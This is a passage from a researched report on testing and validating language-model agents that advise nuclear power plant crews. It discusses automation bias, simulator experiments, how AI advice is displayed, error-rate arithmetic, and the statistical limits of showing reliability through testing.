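Requiring an operator to approve every step protects the plant only if the operator notices wrong steps in time to stop them. US rules keep licensed people in charge of the controls, but the rules cannot guarantee that anyone will notice a bad recommendation. The crew has to doubt the recommendation, find the evidence against it and choose a better action, possibly within a few minutes.

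### How a crew could miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the aid gave no warning. In the NRC's feedwater scenario, a crew with automation bias might have accepted an agent's advice to wait, based on the misleading flow reading, while the steam-generator levels kept falling. If the agent had never mentioned feed and bleed, the crew might have assumed it was not yet needed.

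Situation awareness means noticing what is happening in a changing environment, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Operators who choose each step have to read the gauges, so they build this awareness as they work. Operators who mostly read an agent's proposals have less reason to check the gauges, so they might not know that the levels are falling. A crew with automation bias might know this and still defer to the agent.

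Human-factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the prediction that more automation improves people's performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues support the prediction by citing their own meta-analysis of 18 studies. In that analysis, more automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after a failure.

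Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of those studies used anyone other than students. They found little sign of the predicted pattern in those four, and they doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work.

### Experiments in nuclear simulators

The Halden project, where Bye works, has tested the prediction with professional operators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports on eight licensed crews who carried out procedures in a full-scope simulator, using a manual version and three versions with increasing automation. During the scenarios, the crews had to deal with a pressure relief valve that failed to close.

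Jamieson and Skraaning did not find that crews with more automation handled the valve worse, although the lumberjack effect implies they should have. They also found no effect of automation on workload, and situation awareness improved as automation increased. When they later added data from two more scenarios, they still found no effect on response time or task performance.

Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the procedure software never suggested a wrong step. An aid that works correctly during a plant fault may well help, but a wrong aid can do more damage than a missing one. In a laboratory simulation of process control, people who had learned to depend on an aid diagnosed a fault much less accurately when the aid was wrong than when it was no longer available.

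The measure of situation awareness is also questionable. Operators were asked how important various readings had been, but not what the readings were. An operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved in the task as automation increased. This fits the lumberjack effect, but opinions about unfamiliar software are weaker evidence than performance.

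Slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe two other experiments that contradict the expected harm:

| | Procedure automation, France, 2002 | Automated start-up, Halden, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Helped participants carry out procedures | Took the plant from a cold start to 50% power |
| What people did | Handled routine work and failures | Helped the automation when systems failed |
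| Result | More efficient routine work, with no effect on handling failures, situation awareness or workload | 17 of 144 observations first classed as probable losses of involvement, but no expected drop in performance after closer review |
| Main limitation | Mostly engineers working alone, who could ignore the software | An exploratory study that varied several other conditions at once |

The French experiment's statistics suggest that it had only six participants, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. Together, the three experiments make it hard to claim that automation always leaves nuclear operators less able to cope. They did not measure how often crews reject plausible but wrong recommendations, which an adviser's safety case would rely on crews to do.

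Another set of Halden experiments tested transparency, the principle that a display should make an automatic system's activities, goals and limits visible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews. In two of them, the displays showed what local devices such as interlocks and controllers were doing, and the crews performed better. The benefit did not appear in the third, where software carried out the procedure and had its own display.

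The automation in the third experiment is the most similar to a language-model agent, which also works through a procedure and can describe its actions on a screen. Designers therefore cannot assume that an explanatory display will help operators supervise such an agent, even though a display based on a similar principle works well for a valve controller.

### People reviewing AI advice

Recent experiments outside the nuclear industry suggest that operators may not catch wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with or without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its answer, the tutors did better than the others but were still wrong in 66 per cent of cases, compared with about 76 per cent. Participants who received no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

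Explanations can make wrong advice harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation from a language model. They followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also slowed them down. A crew could similarly spend scarce minutes reading an explanation without judging the advice any better.

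The error rates from these experiments should not be applied directly to a control room. A licensed crew has years of training, several people who can challenge one another, and instruments to check the advice against, so it should catch a larger share of errors. But neither experiment reproduced the deadlines of a plant upset or the other demands on operators' attention. The results mainly show that having a person decide whether to follow the AI's advice does not by itself ensure a high catch rate.

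### What to show the operator

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two broad ways to reduce overreliance. A system can make people consider the evidence for themselves, or it can help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. An AI adviser in a control room could do some of both. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a model in which a display can give the proposed action, the reasons for it, and the projected outcome with its uncertainty.

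Transparency usually helps operators, but not always. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis in which transparency considerably improved accuracy, raised situation awareness and made people more dependent on the automation. That dependence is harmless while the advice is right, so an experiment in which the advice is rarely wrong could make a display look safer than it is.

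The most useful display would give the crew something to check at each point. For a recommendation to begin feed and bleed, it might contain:

| Information | Feedwater example | How the crew can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant evidence | Two steam-generator levels are below half and falling, while one pump shows full flow; each reading has a time | Compare the readings on the control panel |
| Procedure step | The step in FR-H.1 that calls for feed and bleed, with its condition | Read the original text and check that the condition applies |
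| Expected response | Flow from the safety pumps should appear and coolant should leave through the relief valves | Notice quickly if the action has not worked |
| Uncertainty | Water may be returning through an open valve, or the level gauges may be wrong | Choose a reading or an inspection that separates the explanations |

The agent should display the conflicting flow reading even though it counts against the recommendation. If the agent shows only supporting evidence, the crew may not realise that there is a conflict to resolve. A statement such as "95 per cent confident" is useful only if advice with that label has been right about 95 per cent of the time in tests, including tests of unusual upsets.

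Software that retrieves readings and procedure text directly from their sources gives operators information they can verify. The model's account of its reasoning should not replace this information, because it may not match how the model reached the advice.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display of this kind for a commercial plant's control system. It presents diagnoses from AI models but does not choose or carry out the response. They based the design on the mental steps operators go through between an alarm and the choice of an abnormal procedure, and on the information each step requires.

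The screen shows the most likely abnormal state and its procedure number in a yellow panel. Other panels show the time left before a reactor trip and highlight in colour the plant systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A true-or-false table shows whether the plant meets each of the procedure's entry conditions. Operators can select an item to see the current readings, their limits and their trends without leaving the screen.

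Two details of this design could make wrong advice harder to catch. Alternative diagnoses and their confidence levels appear only when an operator selects the main result, so a busy crew might see only one diagnosis. Sensor check results appear only when the software finds a fault. In the NRC scenario, the pump's flow meter could have been working properly while the water went through the wrong valve, so the sensor check might have displayed nothing.

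Showing the leading alternative from the start and listing readings that conflict with the diagnosis would address both problems but would make the screen busier. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and accuracy of diagnosis.

### Advice from several agents

Several agents can divide the work of watching a plant. One might follow alarms, another find procedures and another challenge weak conclusions. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, examines using such a group to support nuclear operators. The agents can read plant data but cannot issue commands. The paper makes an argument about design and does not test the arrangement with crews.

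Each agent works from a snapshot of the plant and the conversation. If an alarm sounds or an operator adjusts a valve while the agent is writing its answer, the answer can be out of date before anyone reads it. Agents can also work from different snapshots. One may treat a pump as available after another has found that it is not, and a third may combine their conclusions without detecting the conflict.

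Operators might take agreement among the agents as confirmation, but language models tend to share errors. Hildebrandt warns that agents may also adopt one another's framing before checking the evidence. If an agent times out, the others may treat its silence as agreement. Hildebrandt proposes that agents report when they have nothing to add, and that the software show which agents are slow or unavailable.

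A crew member who returns to the conversation after several minutes should not have to read all of it. Hildebrandt proposes that operators be able to ask what has changed, what the agents disagree about, which evidence supports a recommendation and which readings are old. Each result from plant data would show its source and time. Operators could also pause the agents to inspect the evidence, but the plant would keep changing during the pause.

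These controls reduce talk, but they still leave the crew with more to supervise than a single adviser would produce. Hildebrandt accepts that one agent is usually easier to validate and supervise for simple questions and answers. When the crew has minutes to act in an upset, one short recommendation backed by evidence from the other agents seems more practical than an open discussion among them.

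### Comparing the result with an unaided crew

Suppose that an agent's advice is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and that the crew catches 80 per cent of those errors in time. The proportion of cases that end in a wrong action because of bad advice is

0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.004, or 0.4%

This is one-fifth the rate of wrong actions from an agent that acts alone with the same error rate, but it may still be higher than the rate for a crew without an agent. If unaided crews take a wrong action in 0.3 per cent of the same cases, the adviser makes the plant less safe, even though it is right 98 per cent of the time.

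The required catch rate depends on how good the crew was to begin with. If the crew never goes wrong when the advice is right, it must catch at least these shares of wrong advice to do no worse than before:

| Wrong actions by unaided crews | Wrong advice that crews must catch |
|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 50% |
| 0.5% | 75% |
| 0.4% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Crews can also reject good advice. If they do so in 1 per cent of the cases where the agent is right, and take a wrong action instead, this adds 0.98 percentage points to the error rate, bringing it to about 1.4 per cent. Training operators to distrust the agent could therefore raise the catch rate and still increase the number of errors.

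A crew, like a gate, may catch wrong advice less often than its average rate when a gauge misleads both the agent and the crew. If all the wrong advice came from such cases and crews caught only 40 per cent of it, the wrong-action rate would be 1.2 per cent.

The failure rate of unaided crews is also uncertain. In the NRC's feedwater study, all four crews began feed and bleed in time, but with so few crews the true failure rate could be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Boring's typical error probabilities for skilled people apply to single actions, and an upset involves many. Crews may also judge poorly without an agent. *Biased decision making in realistic extra-procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) found evidence of bias in the decisions of five licensed crews during simulated emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover.

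### An experiment with seeded errors

A direct test would have the same licensed crews handle upsets in a simulator of their own plant under three conditions: without an agent, with correct advice, and with advice that contains a deliberate error. Each crew would face a different upset in each condition, because crews would remember an upset they had already seen. The researchers would rotate the order of the conditions across crews, and would also rotate the upsets so that each one appears in all three conditions.

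The seeded errors should include mistakes the agent made in earlier simulator runs, because errors invented by researchers may be easier to spot. They should cover a wrong diagnosis, an outdated reading and a missing step, as well as a wrong valve. The crew must have enough evidence and time to catch each error.

The clinical study *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers a useful model for part of this design. It gave 35 physicians and other clinicians 12 time-critical cases. They had no AI support in some cases, an AI summary of the information in others, and a summary with a recommendation in the rest. The study deliberately made some recommendations wrong so that the simulated AI was 75 per cent accurate. A nuclear experiment could use the summary-only condition to test whether operators benefit from having the evidence gathered for them without a recommendation.

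Wrong advice one time in four would be too frequent for a test of an agent that is normally right 98 per cent of the time, because crews would soon learn to expect mistakes. People often miss an aid's first failure and do better on later ones, so each crew's response to its first seeded error is the most informative. Before that error, crews should receive enough correct advice to trust the agent as much as they would in service.

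To measure whether operators catch wrong advice, researchers would need to record the crew's final action and its timing, as well as whether the crew agreed with the agent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes, in which people follow or override advice that is right or wrong. Its task had only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong answer always produced the right one. A reactor crew, however, can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong action, or choose the right one too late.

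An operator who agrees with wrong advice may have made the same error without it, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that some measures cannot separate such cases from reliance. Some experiments solve this by asking people for an initial answer before showing them the advice. That could slow a control-room crew and prompt it to think harder than usual, so the unaided runs would be a better comparison.

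During pauses in some runs, researchers could ask operators what the important readings are and what they expect to happen next. This would avoid the main objection to the Halden measure of situation awareness. After the run, researchers could ask the crew to identify the evidence behind the agent's recommendation. Hildebrandt suggests this as a test of whether people can really supervise such a system.

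The experiment would have to be large by the standards of this field. To estimate a catch rate of around 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 62 independent seeded errors, which means about 62 crews if they count only each crew's first error. If they tested eight crews and all eight caught the error, the true catch rate could still be as low as 69 per cent.

Measuring rare errors by unaided crews would be harder still. Distinguishing a 1 per cent error rate from a 0.5 per cent rate would normally take nearly 5,000 runs in each condition. Researchers would probably have to focus on difficult upsets where crews make more mistakes, then use human reliability analysis to estimate how much those upsets contribute to the total.

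The agent's own error rate is cheaper to measure, since it can run through thousands of simulated upsets without a crew. If w is the share of cases in which its advice is wrong, g is the crew's error rate with good advice and s is its error rate with wrong advice, the overall rate with the agent is

(1 − w)g + ws

Suppose that unaided crews make errors in 1 per cent of cases, that good advice reduces this to 0.5 per cent, and that wrong advice leads them into error in 20 per cent of cases. If the advice were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the overall error rate would be 0.89 per cent, a small improvement. If it were wrong in more than about 2.6 per cent of cases, crews would make fewer errors without the agent.

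## What simulator studies can and cannot show about readiness

Nearly all the evidence about language-model agents at nuclear plants comes from simulators. Researchers can test an agent on thousands of simulated upsets without putting anyone at risk, but how well the results apply to a real control room depends on how closely the simulator resembles the plant and the simulated upsets resemble real ones.

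### From text to a replica control room

The simplest tests don't simulate a plant; they describe an event in words, and the model answers in words. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, gave their EvoTaskTree agents descriptions of nuclear accidents and asked how each might develop and what operators should do. The researchers report an accuracy of up to 100 per cent on incidents the agents had not met before. That score reflects experts' judgement of the answers, not a calculation of whether the advice would have cooled a core.

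*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), a tool for studying human error, has the model DeepSeek-V3.2 act out the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl while software feeds in events from each accident. The simulated operators have the real operators' names, and the model was very probably trained on accounts of both accidents, so it may be reproducing what the crews did instead of predicting what people would do.

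A physics code calculates how a reactor responds to a command. The two codes in the rod experiment by Lee and colleagues calculate how reactor power responds. A basic-principle simulator, designed for teaching, adds a simplified model of the surrounding plant. KAERI uses one that represents a small reactor producing 45 megawatts of electricity, including its turbine and passive safety systems.

A full-scope simulator reproduces a specific plant and its control room, so a crew can work much as it would on shift. The licensed crews in the NRC's feedwater study used one. Some experiments also use real hardware, such as the Texas A&M test rig, which has pumps, pipes and sensors, with up to 15.7 kilowatts of electric heating in place of nuclear fuel.

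| Kind of test | Agent studies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Xiao and colleagues' EvoTaskTree, *TEAM-SimHRA* | A calculated plant response to each action |
| Physics code | Lee and colleagues | Alarms, staff and most equipment |
| Basic-principle simulator | Cha and the earlier KAERI agents | The controls, alarms and staff of a particular plant |
| Prepared checks of the agent's software | Park and colleagues, Kim and colleagues | An upset that runs its full course |
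| Full-scope simulator | Xiao and colleagues' NuHF-Claw | Failures that nobody modelled, and real danger |
| Physical test rig | *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* | Nuclear heat and a full-size plant |
| Chemical-plant simulator | *OperAItor* | The reactor |

None of these studies had a licensed crew and an agent handle an unexplained upset together. NuHF-Claw came closest in its equipment, but its operators were students carrying out planned shutdowns.

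Researchers have also begun to test automatic control on a real reactor. In July 2026, a team from Idaho National Laboratory and two universities remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University (Dalton, 2026, *Researchers Achieve Remote, Autonomous Power Control Of Research Reactor In Real Time*). The engineers called this a US first (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. The test is evidence that remote commands can reach a real reactor safely, but adjusting power is a normal operation, not a response to an upset.

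### What is missing from the simulated upsets

The KAERI software reads and writes values directly in the simulator's memory, so the agent gets the exact pressure or flow rather than a reading from an instrument that could stick or drift. The Texas A&M rig has ordinary measurement error, with flow meters accurate only to within 5 per cent and most thermometers to within 1°C. The NRC's scenario involves a different kind of problem, in which a flow meter correctly measures water going to the wrong place, and researchers have to build that into the test deliberately.

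Real upsets often involve several failures. Kim and colleagues tested one problem at a time and left failures of several components to future work. *OperAItor* shows that broader tests are feasible. Its 20 scenarios, run in a plant model with 113 variables and 11 independent safety functions, include simultaneous faults.

However, that plant has only 22 alarms, far fewer than a reactor control room has. KAERI's tests cannot show whether the agent could find the important alarm among dozens that arrive within a minute or two, because a detection program removes the need for it to do so.

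Simulated valves move as soon as the software commands them. At Davis-Besse, staff had to go deep into the plant to open some valves by hand. An agent supporting such a crew would have to track which requests staff had not yet carried out. In a full-scope simulator, an instructor can play a worker on the telephone who reports a jammed valve or misunderstands a request.

Simulator studies can just as easily leave out delays. *OperAItor* pauses its simulated plant while the agent generates a response, and Park and colleagues have not yet validated how their own system handles slow responses.

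Cha's trip and restart is also limited because it is a planned sequence. The agent knows its task and which procedure applies from the start, and the equipment works. Cha chose the task partly because each step has clear criteria for success. In an unexplained upset, the agent would have to find out what had failed before it could choose a procedure. The KAERI results are therefore evidence about whether an agent can follow a long procedure, but they show little about whether it can diagnose a fault. Cha lists the single scenario among the study's limitations.

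### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that an agent handles n independent upsets without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe this "Rule of Three" as a good approximation.

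| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

30,000 runs are practical for software alone. At the average time and cost of Cha's three-agent runs, they would take about 76 days one after another and cost about $10,000. With licensed crews, at an hour per run, they would take one simulator about 15 years of normal working hours. If one run fails, the limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n for n runs, so a claim of one failure in 10,000 would need about 47,000 runs.

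A run counts as clean only if the scoring would have revealed a failure. Drug trials that report no serious side effects raise the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for such effects, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the scoring catches only half of an agent's failures, the upper limit on its failure rate after 100 clean runs is 6 per cent rather than 3. Scoring based only on the final state may well catch fewer than half.

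### Why repeats do not count as new upsets

The Rule of Three assumes that the runs are independent samples of the upsets the agent will face. Repeats of one upset are not. Suppose that an agent always mishandles one kind of upset in ten and never fails at the rest. Its true failure rate is 10 per cent if all kinds are equally common, but 100 runs may not reveal it:

| How the evaluator uses 100 runs | Chance of a clean record |
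|---|---|
| 100 runs of one upset | 90% |
| 10 runs each of 10 upsets | 35% |
| 1 run each of 100 upsets | 0.003% |

Real agents are less consistent than this one, so repeats usually add some information. If an evaluator runs each upset m times, for n runs in total, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same upset. With 10 runs of each of 10 upsets and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs are worth about 18.

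Cha's 100 runs of one scenario can show how much an agent's behaviour varies on the same task. The single runs in *OperAItor* cover more faults, but they cannot show whether a success was lucky or dependable. An evaluator needs both repeated runs and a range of faults, but if time is short, testing a new upset is usually more useful than repeating an old one.

The mix of upsets in a simulator study matters as much as their number. An agent's overall failure rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all kinds of upset, where wᵢ is the share of real upsets that are of kind i and pᵢ is the agent's failure rate in that kind. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1 per cent of ordinary upsets and 10 per cent of those with a misleading instrument. If the second kind makes up 1 per cent of the test but 10 per cent of real upsets, the measured failure rate is about 0.2 per cent, but the true rate is about 1.1 per cent.

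Nuclear engineers have faced this problem with conventional software. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), published by the NRC, describes a method for estimating how often a digital safety system fails when the plant needs it. A related paper, *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, applies such testing to control software for an experimental loop at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. This second paper treats reliability as depending on both the software's defects and the conditions that trigger them, including past inputs and the software's internal state.

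This approach does not require anyone to read the program, so in principle it would also work for a language model. The hard part would be specifying the conditions, because an agent's inputs include the whole course of an upset and whatever an operator types, while a control loop has a limited set of inputs.

Evaluators can use event reports and a plant's risk assessment to make a first estimate of the mix of upsets an agent will face, but introducing the agent may change that mix. If crews ask for advice mainly when they are confused, an unusually large share of the upsets the agent sees will involve conflicting evidence. Because a realistic mix would consist mostly of minor faults, evaluators also need to test rare, dangerous upsets far more often than they occur, then weight the results by how often each type of upset is expected.

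### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a long period without failures can justify. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time t is

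t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch a billion failure-free hours. Roughly the same holds for upsets. After an agent has handled 100 independent upsets successfully, such an observer should give it about a 50 per cent chance of handling the next 100 without a failure.

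An observer with a strong prior belief in the software needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that belief. In one example, someone who requires a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief. A developer's good record helps only a little: if five products from the same method have all succeeded, an observer with no other information should give the next one a 6 in 7 chance of success. Separately written versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Language models that check one another have a similar weakness. A formal proof applies to a description of the system, and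 that description may not match the real world.

Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In data from one military-style command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than 4 times as long. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and testing can give confidence in the fix only if the software is run for a long time again.

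The lowest failure probability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They were responding to readers who thought their earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand. They also noted that faster computers had already made much longer tests feasible, but that this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each result is correct.

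More simulator runs do not correct errors in the simulator or the scoring rules used to evaluate a reactor agent. Thirty thousand runs on a simulator that misrepresents a relief valve would give a very precise but incorrect estimate of the agent's performance in a real plant.

The argument matters most for an agent meant to replace a highly reliable system. The proposed UK version of the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, needed a protection system that fails no more than once in a billion demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Demonstrating that reliability under the Rule of Three would take three billion tests without a failure.

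An agent that only gives advice needs much less testing. In the example at the end of the last section, crews did better with the agent as long as its advice was wrong in less than about 2.6 per cent of cases. To show that the rate is below 2 per cent, an evaluator would need to test the agent on about 150 independent upsets if it gave no wrong advice, or about 530 if its advice was wrong in five of them. That is feasible, but the upsets would have to differ from one another.

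### From single actions to whole runs

An agent can score well on individual actions and still make a mistake in many long procedures. In the earlier 66-action example, an agent with no gate that gets each action right with 99 per cent probability has this chance of a clean run:

0.99^66 ≈ 51.5%

For 99.9 per cent of runs to be clean, the agent could make only about one error in 66,000 actions.

Tests made up of separate questions can make a model look more reliable than it would be over a long run. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on questions from the US operator licensing exam, including many that depend on a diagram. The exam covers reactor physics, plant systems and emergency procedures, so a poor score would be a bad sign. But a model that answered 99 per cent of such questions correctly could still make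 an error in about half of its long runs, even if running a plant were no harder than answering the questions.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because an agent may notice and correct a mistake, some mistakes do no harm, and errors tend to cluster in a few runs. Evaluators should therefore measure whole runs directly and use the formula mainly as a warning about scores for single actions.

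### When the model, prompt or procedure changes

A test result describes the whole system tested, including the software around the model. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) reports results on 200 requests to set up an engineering simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in none when it worked alone and in 90 per cent when it had software that supplied reference material, checked its work and stored what it had learned. Google's Gemma 4, a smaller model that users can run on their own computers, went from 5 to 76.5 per cent. Changing the surrounding software could therefore affect results more than changing the model.

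| Change | Why old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | It may fail in upsets that the old one handled | All automated runs, and crew trials if its errors or explanations differ |
| New prompt or search software | The model receives different information | All automated runs |
| Revised procedure | The right action may have changed, and an old copy may remain in the agent's documents | The conversion into software, and every upset that uses the procedure |
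| Modified plant | The simulator may no longer match it | Tests of the simulator, then the affected upsets |
| New rule in a gate | It may block a necessary action | Tests of the rule, and the upsets in which it applies |

Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) set out a scheme in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* for choosing tests at each stage of a nuclear language model's life, from preparing its data to monitoring it in service. The later tests include automatic requalification and a comparison with past performance, to detect drift. They think a limited set of tests may be enough for a slight refinement of a well-established model.

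That makes sense for a document search tool, but for an agent used in upsets, it is hard to know in advance that a refinement is slight. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and nobody has produced one for two versions of a language model. A sensible first step is to run the old and new versions on the same upsets and read every case where they differ. But however well the old version did, 1,000 runs of the new one without a failure only support, by themselves, an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate.

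Evaluators need to keep some upsets hidden from the developers. If developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes a fixed set of tests, the tests gradually stop measuring how it handles other upsets.

A plant owner can avoid unplanned changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract would have to guarantee that the same version remains available for as long as the safety case relies on it. Vyas and colleagues list model lifecycle management among the main constraints on using such agents in process plants.

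The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from the trials so far. Most of the nuclear trials used models well behind the best of late 2026, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and even *OperAItor*, which appeared in November 2026, tested only small models. A stronger model might no longer lose track of a limit in a long conversation, but it might also fail in ways that these trials did not look for. The old failures are worth testing for in current models, but they are not evidence that those models do or do not share them.

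### How the industry tests operators and control rooms

Plants already rely on simulators for decisions about safety. In the US, ANS's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), the standard known as ANSI/ANS-3.5, sets out what a full-scope simulator must be able to do before an owner may use it to train and examine operators. The first edition appeared in 1979, and the 1998 edition introduced scenario-based testing, in which engineers check the simulator with the same scenarios that instructors use for training.

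In answers to questions from meetings in 2003 and 2004, the NRC said that the industry's main problems with simulator testing were tests with too narrow a scope, weak criteria for fidelity, and poor evaluation of the results. Developers of language-model agents could easily repeat these mistakes. A simulator that meets the standard is suitable for training people, but it may still be inaccurate in the unusual states an agent might drive it into.

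Simulators are also used to help decide who may operate a reactor. Candidates for an operator's licence take a written exam and an operating test with only a small number of scenarios. One could reasonably ask why an agent should need to be tested on thousands of scenarios.

Examiners can infer more from a person's simulator performance than from a language model's. They know how people learn, what kinds of mistakes people make, and that the candidate has trained for months or years. A candidate who handles several upsets calmly and can explain how the plant works is unlikely to be helpless in a similar upset. That inference is much weaker for a language model, because a small change of wording or a longer conversation can produce an unexpected failure. The owner can also replace a model overnight with a new version, to which the earlier results may not apply. Operators also work in crews,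 so the exam is not the only protection against a candidate's weaknesses.

The test of a new control room is a closer model for testing an agent that advises the crew. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing how a plant's design suits the people who run it, calls for integrated system validation. In workshop papers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes this as a performance test of the hardware, software and personnel together. An advisory agent should therefore be tested together with the crew.

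NRC's *Integrated System Validation* asks for a logical and defensible inference from the test to performance in the real plant. The inference rests on four forms of validity, and the published agent trials have weaknesses in each:

| Form of validity | What the test needs | Weakness in agent trials |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | A plant, displays and people like those in service | Simplified plants, with students or no crew |
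| Performance representation | Measures that reflect safety | Completion rates that do not count dangerous errors |
| Test design | A procedure that does not distort the result | Upsets that the agent's developers chose themselves |
| Statistical conclusion | Enough suitable data for the claim | Few different upsets |

Boring and colleagues add that NUREG-0711 puts almost all the emphasis on this one test near the end of a project. They recommend testing at every stage, so that faults are found while they are still easy to correct. This is especially useful for agents, because most early tests need no crew.

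### A ladder of evidence for operator support

A safety case for an adviser might begin with a claim such as this: for a listed set of upsets, crews at this plant respond at least as safely with this version of the agent as without it. Each part of that sentence limits the claim, and each needs its own evidence. The owner could collect the evidence in stages, from the cheapest to the most realistic:

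| Rung | What happens | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded events | The agent reads data from past upsets and gives its advice | It can recognise known upsets from real plant data and find the right procedure |
| 2. Automated simulator runs | It faces thousands of varied upsets without a crew | Its advice is wrong in less than a stated share of a defined mix |
| 3. Stress tests | Engineers add false readings, several failures, alarm floods and delays on the plant's own simulator | It gives a warning or stays silent when it cannot give sound advice |
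| 4. Full-scope trials with crews | Licensed crews handle upsets without advice, with good advice and with wrong advice | Crews perform at least as well with it, and catch enough of its errors in time |
| 5. Silent running | It receives live data at the real plant, but the crew does not see its output | It works with the plant's actual instruments and delays, and seldom raises false alarms |

The safety case also needs claims that testing cannot establish. Engineers would have to show from the design that the agent has no route to the controls and that its failure cannot disable the ordinary displays. The owner would need a rule for which changes send the agent back to an earlier stage.

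Recorded events are a good place to start because the data are real, including the faulty readings. But they cannot show what would have happened if the crew had followed the agent's advice. Evaluators also have to stop the recording before the crew's actions reveal the answer. Famous accidents are nearly useless as tests because the model may have been trained on the investigation reports.

Evaluators use the automated runs to gather statistics and the stress tests to find weaknesses that a realistic mix of scenarios would rarely expose. They should not include stress-test results in the average failure rate unless they weight those results by how often the tested conditions occur. A rig with real sensors can help at this stage by revealing timing and noise problems that the simulator does not show.

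Trials with crews are the only kind of simulator study that measures how the agent affects people, but they rely on automated runs to establish how often its advice is wrong. The owner cannot combine the two results if the crews see mainly obvious errors while the automated runs show that the agent's usual errors are subtle.

Running the agent silently in a real plant reveals what the simulator's builders left out, such as a sensor that has read slightly high for years or a maintenance job that sets off the same alarm every week. Reviewers can compare the agent's output with what the crew did, without assuming that either was right. However, this is a slow way to collect data on upsets. If a reactor has one serious upset a year, observing 100 would take a century. Fifty similar reactors running the same version could do it in two years, but by then the supplier would probably have replaced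 the model several times.
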